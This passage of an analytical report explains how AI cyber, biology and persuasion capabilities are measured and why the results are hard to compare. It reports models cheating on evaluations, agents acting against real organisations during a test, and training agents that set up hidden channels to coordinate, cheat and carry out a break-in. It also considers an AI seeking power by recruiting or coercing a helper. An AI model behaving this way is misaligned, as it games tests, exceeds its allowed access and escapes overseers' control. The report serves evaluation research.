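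Long chains of steps magnify small differences in reliability. If every step had the same chance of success *q*, and one failure ended the attempt, a model would finish 32 steps with probability *q*^32. It would finish 19% of the time at 95% per step, and 72% of the time at 99%. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again, but this helps explain how a modest improvement can turn a range from nearly impossible to routine.

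The measured gap between models also depends on whether evaluators count steps or completed attacks. In July 2026, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presented a joint British and American evaluation of a Chinese model. On The Last Ones, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5, a score about 1.7 times as high. But Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models completed it in six or seven. Neither ratio is a true measure of relative skill, because the steps don't represent equal amounts of skill and completion is scored only as pass or fail.

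Ten attempts is also a small sample, and six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to over 80%. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and chance alone could produce a difference of that size. The later version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

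### Results from autumn 2026

AISI has since built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest one, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

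The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also faster and cheaper, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the range to last much longer. Scores rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, so this range, too, can no longer show how much better the next model is. The result also can't be converted directly into a time horizon, because it is a success rate on one network, and fitting a time-horizon curve requires a series of tasks of different lengths.

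The security firm Irregular uses real software and devices in its FrontierCyber suite, again without planting weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm had grouped them in advance by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
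| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so predicted difficulty was a poor guide to actual difficulty for an AI. The suite is far from saturated, unlike Zero Energy. On a separate set of multi-stage scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for its predecessor. Irregular found that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

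Models that anyone can download are some months behind leading closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released for download in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June, on three new cyber ranges. Neither model completed the hardest range.

### The token budget

A model's score depends heavily on how many tokens evaluators let it use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with Irregular from March 2026, found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI described a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a little over five points per doubling. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose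 from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

A low token cap shortens the measured horizon because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an AI uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task and billions on a week's work. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to about 14. The suite's longest task in May was 12 hours, so the higher figure is probably in part an extrapolation.

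The token budget also changes the apparent rate of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI found the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

Even 50 million tokens may be too few. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested ten models on 71 of AISI's tasks. All ten were still improving when they reached that cap, so their scores are lower bounds. The evaluators did help the models by telling them whether they had solved a task and letting them keep trying until they had.

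The caps are low compared with what a serious attacker could spend. An average AISI run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Ten runs at $10 each with four successes would give $25. This figure tends to fall at first as the budget grows, because more runs succeed, and then to rise as models use tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. It does not include the damage a hack might do.

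### Human time as a yardstick

Expert working time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI, which can struggle with tasks people do quickly and easily complete ones they find hard. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, even as the average improved. Experts also differ in speed, and AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks. If the estimated times for those tasks were double the true times, the best models' horizons would be overestimated and the trend would look too steep.

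A success can also be misleading if the model cheated. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer in a way the evaluators did not intend may still show dangerous resourcefulness, but not necessarily the skill the task was meant to measure.

Test conditions have also changed over time. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation, even though it had built a simulated network for the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explained that the institute paused its highest-risk tests and tightened internet access before resuming. The tighter controls make some later scores harder to compare with earlier ones, and they restrict internet access that a real attacker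 would have.

### Undefended networks and a foothold

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-defended company because the model starts with access to the network. As of July 2026, AISI's ranges also had no active defenders or defensive software, and models weren't penalized for setting off alerts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argued that evaluators should add active defenders.

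Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Zorz noted that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the models' public versions. The network is small and has no cloud services or real users, but it also lacks the old and badly maintained systems that many companies run, so it is not easier to attack than a real network in every respect.

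These shortcuts make an attacker look stronger than it would be against alert defenders. Low token caps make it look weaker, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### From a horizon to a date

The earlier formula for the time left assumed a steady yearly gain. For a horizon that keeps doubling, with the threshold *T* and the present position *P* both given as horizons, it becomes:

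time left = doubling time × log₂(*T* / *P*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold were a working year of 2,000 hours. AISI's low-budget horizon of 2 hours, doubling every 4.7 months, would take ten doublings and nearly four years to reach it. The high-budget horizon of 14 hours, doubling every 2.9 months, would take about seven doublings and 21 months. The choice of token budget alone moves the date by more than two years, and both forecasts extrapolate far beyond the longest task in the suite.

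No evidence supports the 2,000-hour figure. AISI wrote in May that its results do not show "when AI will reach any particular capability threshold", or how well these abilities would work against defended, real-world systems. Zero Energy has since provided some evidence on defended systems, but not on the threshold. A range run ends when the model gains control of its target, so none of these ranges tests whether an AI could keep that control if the owners tried to regain it.

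## How biological capability is measured: knowledge tests and help given to people

Biology has no safe equivalent of a cyber range, and a language model usually needs people to do the physical work. Researchers therefore rely mainly on question sets, which compare an AI's answers with those of human experts, and uplift trials, which compare people who have AI with people who do not.

### Question sets

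The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical laboratory problems. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must identify exactly which ones are true. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question about once in 1,000, so low scores are normal. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that experts scored 22% when they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI and their colleagues. (An LLM is a large language model, and *in silico* means on a computer.)

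In early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That figure only ranks the model against experts, so it can't rise once a model has outperformed all of them. Developers used to cite below-expert scores as evidence that a model was safe, but they can no longer do so for most of these tests because models now beat experts on them.

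Some newer tests measure more than recall. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two that OpenAI reported in November 2026. (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a new model.) In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 results that academics had not yet published, so the model can't have read the answers. In the other, the model carries out simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms. However, a simulation includes only the difficulties its designers put into it, and much of what goes wrong in a laboratory is unexpected.

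### Harmless stand-ins

A trial with a real weapon would be too dangerous. Beginners make mistakes, and even a trial without accidents could produce a weapon and a tested recipe for making it. Researchers therefore choose a harmless task that requires similar skills.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) say that a task for measuring uplift should be safe even when people get it wrong, resemble something an attacker would do, and be so hard that almost nobody can finish it without AI, since a trial can't detect uplift if everyone succeeds anyway. They thought finding a task both representative and hard enough would take an immense investment.

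Their own pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tested ten employees with no laboratory experience. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. On the first attempt at a three-day procedure, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still have at least three of the four successes by chance about a quarter of the time. The paper's figures for second attempts in the group without AI are inconsistent. One more person finished, which should make two of five, but the stated total is three. Staff also helped participants who got stuck.

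The pilot was more useful for showing how AI help goes wrong. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run for the research non-profit Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning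 which group they were in.

Participants attempted a warm-up exercise, three core tasks that resemble the work of producing a virus, and a follow-up measurement. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The virus they worked with cannot reproduce on its own, and Active Site describes it as simpler to build than some disease-causing viruses. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

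The researchers had decided in advance that their main measure would be completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The measured uplift was therefore slightly negative, at −1.4 percentage points. On most of the individual tasks, however, the AI group did better:

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
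|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Follow-up measurement | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the difference on the first core task came close (*P* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was wider (80% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, and testing several tasks makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance.

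The AI group also completed the first core task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work after the warm-up into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because the same people moved through the steps in order, and a group that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead.

### What nine completions can show

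Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four of them in the AI group. If AI made no difference, each of the nine would be about equally likely to be in either group, and at least four would be in the AI group about 76% of the time. Hong and colleagues reported this probability as a *P*-value of 0.759. It is not the probability that AI is useless. Two more completions in the AI group would have raised its completion rate to 7.8%, above the other group's.

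The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI lowering a novice's chance of success from 6.6% to under 2% or raising it to about 17%. A fivefold improvement looks very unlikely, but the trial doesn't rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few completions would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completion, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for far more successes, about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group.

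Other specialists also overestimated the novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results before they were known. A wet lab is one where people handle physical samples. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed with the internet and 27% with AI. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

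The median forecast was that 27% of novices would finish with the AI of 2025 and 12% without it. The 27% was far too high, since four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which suggests a true rate between about 1% and 13%. But the size of AI's contribution remains uncertain, because the forecast ratio of 2.25 between the two rates lies inside the trial's confidence interval.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with AI succeeded at a typical task 1.42 times as often as people without it, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of at least some benefit. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they chose in advance. A modest benefit still seems most plausible, since results on the individual tasks and intermediate steps mostly suggest one.

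### The same generation of models at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found much larger uplift on tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

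With AI, novices' accuracy on these very hard questions rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is 12 percentage points higher and roughly three and a half times as high. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), not a ratio of the two accuracy rates.

Novices using AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, compared with the experts' 22%. The experts' time limit may have lowered their scores. AI helped novices on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so people without AI already had much of what they needed.

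The models often did better on their own than novices did using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. The novices evidently rejected good answers, asked poor questions or both. Safety filters did little to hold the novices back, since about 90% of those with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the filters.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

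Participants in both studies had access to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain the disagreement. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. A correct answer completes a task at a computer, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry out the work, often over several days, and notice when something has gone wrong.

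Part of this ability is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to put into words, such as practised hand movements or a sense of when a sample looks unhealthy. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe in text. Tacit knowledge may still be a smaller barrier than it sounds. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people pick up basic manual skills within days or weeks, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years, and that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The Active Site trial gives some support to the claim that basic skills are learned quickly. Its designers had expected the first core task to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people without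 AI succeeded.

The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the second core task, the only one on which that group did worse. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable approach, which they could do at a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who got that far had requested the right materials. But many had also requested wrong ones and used them. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

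The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41%, higher than the 21% implied by the original count. If all 60 people had started with such a plan and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who can recognise a good plan may also be better at laboratory work. Even with the right plan, 17 of the 29 failed, so physical work was still a serious obstacle.

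Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If so, a repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift. After seeing the 2025 results, but before the reanalysis appeared, Parry's forecasters expected only a small change. They predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

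How people use AI also matters. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. But using AI more may not help, since heavier users did no better on the first core task.

Researchers can rerun a question set on the day a new model comes out, but a laboratory trial takes too long to keep up with new releases. METR put the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and noted that developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The results of the largest laboratory trial therefore apply to models that are now about a year and a half old.

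### Novices and experts

Some critics think that help to experts matters more than help to novices. A trained biologist knows what to ask, can spot a bad answer and may lack only one piece of knowledge. Some past attackers had this kind of background, including the leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme, who had graduate degrees. Experts would also be the first to benefit from a better model, so by the time a trial showed beginners succeeding, experts might have had dangerous help for years.

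The usual argument for testing novices is that there are far more of them than experts. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if they had the means. That makes 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with biology PhDs. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same risk. This is a good reason to keep testing novices, although an expert could be 1,500 times as likely to succeed if a novice's chance is close to zero.

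The number of people an AI can help matters much less for a takeover, because an AI seeking power could look for one capable helper and deceive, pay or threaten that person. In that case, how much the AI helps experts is the more relevant measure, and there is less evidence on it.

Most of that evidence comes from developers. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic asked experts to work with the model on attack scenarios and give their opinion of its help on an ordinal scale from 0 to 4. A 0 meant no help beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and a 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading specialist. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant help that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields.

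Anthropic also ran a harmless counterpart in which five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The two teams with plant-disease expertise scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from those of the three generalist teams. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team tried it that way, so the exercise did not measure uplift. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, which supports the critics' view that experts can get more out of the same AI.

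Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the same conclusion about that model. In June, though, Anthropic had written that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if its safeguards were removed. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with the conclusion about Mythos 5.1 but objected that it rested on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check.

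A proper trial would be harder to run with experts than with novices. METR pointed out that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Experts also differ widely in experience, so two small groups may be unequal from the start. Researchers could reduce that problem by having each expert do comparable tasks with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten non-scientists.

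In trials with experts, people would probably still decide when to consult the AI, what to show it and whether to follow its advice, as participants did at Los Alamos and Active Site. An AI pursuing its own plan could instead ask its helper for a photograph at every stage and give one instruction at a time, which might avoid some of the mistakes that held the novices back.

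## Why the three results do not convert into one another

Tests of persuasion, hacking and biology can all produce percentages, but those percentages measure different things. In the second petition experiment, a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts. In the Active Site trial, 5.2% of novices with AI finished the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of novices with only the internet. The persuasion figure is a change in how many people signed, the hacking figure is the AI's own success rate, and the biology figures compare two groups of novices. Reducing these results to 20, 60 and −1 therefore does not show that AI is good at hacking, fair at persuasion and no use in biology.

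### What each percentage counts

| | Petitions | Cyber range | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 19.7 points more | 6 of 10 | 5.2% against 6.6% |
| Unit | People who sign | Attempts that reach the end | People who finish three tasks |
| Who acts | The AI talks, then a person signs | The AI alone | A novice, with an AI's advice |
| Baseline | People who had a neutral chat with an AI | None | Novices with only the internet |
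| Meaning of 100 | Everyone signs after the AI's pitch and nobody signs without it | The AI completes every attempt on this network | Every novice with AI finishes |

The petition figure is a gain over a control group, so its maximum depends on how many people would have signed anyway. If 30% sign after a neutral chat, the largest possible gain is 70 percentage points. The cyber range has no control group and arguably needs none, since an attack can't succeed unless someone launches it. The laboratory trial does need one, because some novices finished without AI. In that trial, 5.2% of novices with AI finished, compared with 6.6% of those without it, so the result is no evidence that AI helped.

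The range percentage measures how reliably one model repeats a feat, while the laboratory percentage measures the share of people who succeeded. Four of the 77 novices with AI succeeded, perhaps because each novice had about a 5% chance, or perhaps because those four had an aptitude that the other 73 lacked. The difference matters for further attempts. A new run gives the model a fresh chance, but the novices could already repeat each task as often as they liked for eight weeks, so more tries might do little for those who had failed.

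A score of 100% can also be out of reach, or easy to reach, for reasons that have little to do with the AI's ability. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues counted 13 people in the AI group as failures because they dropped out or missed too many sessions. Perfect advice could have raised the group's score to 83% at most, unless it also kept people attending. In cyber, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on Zero Energy, and Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on two kinds of small, self-contained hacking challenge. But GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on challenges about evading detection.

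### Cohen's *h*

Statisticians have a standard remedy for results in different units, the standardised effect size. For averages, the usual version divides the difference between two groups by the spread of individual scores, so that a gain in exam marks and a gain in height both come out in standard deviations. For percentages, one version is Cohen's *h*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. Champely, in *Effect size calculation for proportions*, a manual page for a statistics package, gives the formula:

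*h* = 2 arcsin(√*p*₁) − 2 arcsin(√*p*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two proportions, and the angles are in radians. The formula gives a larger *h* for a gap near 0% or 100% than for an equal gap near 50%. A rise from 1% to 6% gives an *h* of 0.29, while a rise from 50% to 55% gives only 0.10. This is because chance produces less variation near 0% and 100%, so a gap of a given size is easier to detect there. *h* also works when one of the proportions is zero, whereas a ratio would require dividing by zero.

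For the laboratory trial, *p*₁ is 4/77 and *p*₂ is 5/76:

*h* = 0.460 − 0.519 ≈ −0.06

For the range, we can compare Mythos Preview with the earlier models, none of which ever finished. Then *p*₁ is 0.6 and *p*₂ is 0:

*h* = 1.772 − 0 ≈ 1.77

As a rule of thumb, Cohen called an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though he advised researchers to use benchmarks from their own field where they could. The range result is more than twice his benchmark for a large effect. The laboratory result is below his benchmark for a small one, but it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.38 to 0.26. The petition result lies between them. Its gain of 19.7 points gives an *h* of 0.92 if nobody would have signed otherwise, 0.51 if 10% would have and 0.40 if 40% would have.

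All three results now have the same unit, but they measure different things. The −0.06 measures how much the AI of mid-2025 changed what novices could do. The 1.77 measures how much better a model from spring 2026 was than its predecessors at attacking one network. To match the cyber comparison, a biological trial would have to compare novices who had new models with novices who had only old ones, and nobody in the Active Site trial had only old ones.

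Uplift to people has been measured in cyber as well as in biology. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant. An 18-point rise gives an *h* between 0.36 and 0.88, depending on the baseline, which is less than half of 1.77. On the harder attacks, *h* would be close to zero. So even within cyber, measuring uplift to people instead of progress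 between models can shrink an enormous effect to a negligible one.

### What else changes an effect size

The effect size reported for a teaching method depends on the comparison group, the participants and the test, as well as on the teaching. In *Princesses are bigger than Elephants*, the education researcher Adrian Simpson argued that league tables of teaching methods therefore make the same mistake as judging the size of things by how much of a photograph they fill. That share also depends on the camera and on where the photographer stood. In his imagined example, princesses fill 24% of their photographs on average and elephants only 18%, so people who judge size this way conclude that princesses are bigger.

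Simpson was writing mainly about differences between averages, divided by the spread of the scores. Since *h* involves no such division, his objection that a more uniform group of pupils inflates the result does not carry over directly, but his other objections do.

His example for the comparison group was a numeracy programme whose effect was 0.21 compared with ordinary lessons, but about −0.05 compared with an equal amount of some other one-to-one help. The range result changes even more with the comparison, although Mythos Preview's own performance stays the same. Its *h* of 1.77 falls to 0.61 if the comparison is GPT-5.5, which finished 3 of 10 attempts, and would be −1.37 if the comparison were a hypothetical human expert who always finished.

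The choice of test matters as much. Simpson cited a language programme with an effect of 0.29 on a grammar test and 0.01 on a word-reading test. In the Active Site trial, *h* was −0.06 for finishing all three core tasks but 0.28 for finishing the first. In the second petition experiment, the same conversations with the AI raised the same people's support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations, which counts as small, but had an effect of at least 0.40 on signatures.

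If one group always succeeds and the other never does, *h* reaches its maximum of π, or about 3.14, however easy or hard the task. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy gives that value, because Astra succeeded every time and Sol never did. Comparing children before and after a lesson in tying shoelaces would give the same value if none could do it before and all could afterwards.

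According to Simpson, relative effect sizes indicate relative effectiveness only when everything else that affects them is equal. This is nearly true when two models attack the same cyber range with the same token budget, but not when one study uses a petition and the other a computer network.

### Helper, attacker or persuader

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as an increase in a user's ability to cause harm, so uplift isn't meant to measure what an AI could do by itself. A pocket calculator gets every simple sum right but gives almost no uplift to someone who is brilliant at mental arithmetic. Even though a road map can't drive, it gives a lost driver a great deal of uplift.

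Uplift can therefore be far lower than the AI's own ability. Many participants in RAND's trial failed at the hacking challenges even with eight hours and a chatbot. RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models act on a computer. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real hacking knowledge, and people did little except deal with stalled processes.

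Some of that gap reflects progress between models, since the participants used models from August 2025 or earlier. Half of those with AI also had a model refuse to answer at least once. The way people used AI probably mattered too. A chatbot's user has to understand each suggestion, type it in and report what happened, and can make a mistake at each step. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that in biology, models alone often answered questions better than novices did with their help.

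Uplift can also overstate what an AI could do for itself. A human criminal can do physical work and has money, a legal identity and a motive. The novices in the Active Site trial wanted to succeed, and the researchers paid them by the hour, with a bonus at the end. Even if all 77 people in the AI group had finished, the result would not have shown that an AI could find one person willing to do dangerous work for it.

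Persuasion tests measure whether an AI can produce that willingness, which participants in the laboratory trial had from the start. An AI trying to obtain a pathogen might need to recruit a helper and then guide the work, in which case the two abilities would be successive steps in one plan. If it had a 10% chance of recruiting someone capable, and that person had a 20% chance of finishing, the plan would have a 2% chance of working. Multiplying the chances combines the two abilities without converting one into the other. Neither experiment provides those chances, because signing a petition about trees is very different from agreeing to help with a weapon.

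### One success or many

An attacker who needs only one break-in and can keep trying does not need a high success rate. If attempts are independent and each has a 60% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.4^*n*, which is 94% after three. The same calculation makes the laboratory figures less reassuring. Among 50 new novices with a 5.2% chance each, at least one would finish the harmless tasks about 93% of the time. Among 50 with only the internet and a 6.6% chance each, at least one would finish about 97% of the time.

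However, real attempts are not independent. One software update can block every later attack that relies on the same weakness, and 50 people trying to make a weapon are much easier to notice than one. The calculation shows only that a rate of 5% can be worrying when a single success is enough.

Mass persuasion is different, because changing one person's mind, however dramatically, hardly helps a campaign that needs 100,000 extra signatures. At 19.7 extra signatures per 100 conversations, the AI would have to talk to about 508,000 people. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour, and suggested that getting people to engage with the AI at all may be the main obstacle.

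But an AI does not always need to persuade many people. To get a password from a company's staff, it needs only one person to give in. Its success then depends on the most susceptible employee it can reach, and its average effect on thousands of people matters little.

### Opponents who adapt

In the laboratory tasks, cells could die, but no opponent adapted to what the novice did. The Last Ones had no defenders either, and RAND noted that once evaluators add them, the results will depend on their skill. A chess player's win rate likewise depends on the strength of the opponents.

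A fixed success rate cannot describe a contest in which each side changes its methods in response to the other, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. According to a timeline that CSIS describes, OpenAI discovered weeks beforehand that models in training were using shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat. The company fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days, the AI agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in. Afterwards, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

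In persuasion, the target can become warier, and other people can warn them or argue back. The petition experiments limited both kinds of resistance, because participants talked to the AI briefly and alone, and the AI had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. In biology, the defenses act before and after the laboratory work, through DNA screening and outbreak response. If both became twice as effective, the takeover threshold would rise, but the laboratory success rate would stay the same.

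### Physical work that remains

An AI that succeeds in a range run has carried out the whole attack, at least in simulation, whereas a novice who finished the Active Site tasks still had much left to do. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, and they set the tasks as separate exercises instead of one continuous project. They cautioned that the results do not show that participants could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project without more expertise or resources. They also warned against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that AI could do, since AI might help more with better tools and more practised users.

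How much a success rate matters also depends on how many physical trials someone can run. CSIS describes scientists who used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. That is about 5%, almost the same as the success rate of novices with AI in the Active Site trial. But it is a percentage of designs, so experts who can test hundreds of them can expect several to work, while a person with no laboratory can't test any.

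### What better tests could change

Some of these differences come from design choices that researchers could change. The RAND and Active Site trials already have similar designs, and researchers could match them more closely by using the same models, recruiting people with similar experience and removing the safety filters in both. They could extend the design to persuasion by asking people to win others over with and without an AI's help. CSIS recommends tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model.

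Researchers could also make biology tests more like the cyber ranges by letting an AI direct laboratory robots or a helper who does only what the AI asks. They could put defenders in every range, as RAND proposes, and run far more than ten attempts. These changes would give each ability one result for the AI acting alone and another for the AI helping a person, so nobody would have to compare an AI's solo hacking with a novice's laboratory work. Tests with real weapons or months of real manipulation would still be unethical, so researchers would have to rely partly on extrapolation to estimate the most dangerous levels of ability.

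Even perfectly matched trials would not make the results interchangeable. Suppose AI raised novices' success by 30 points in persuasion, hacking and laboratory work. The three gains would be equal partly because of which petition, network and laboratory task the researchers chose. A less popular petition or a better-protected network would have produced different numbers. To call the three tasks equally difficult, the researchers would need a measure of difficulty independent of the tests.

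Better test design also cannot remove the differences between the three routes. Some goals need one success and others need many, some opponents adapt, and pathogens require physical work. A more realistic test would reproduce these differences more faithfully, which might make the three results look even less alike.

### No common unit is not the same as no comparison

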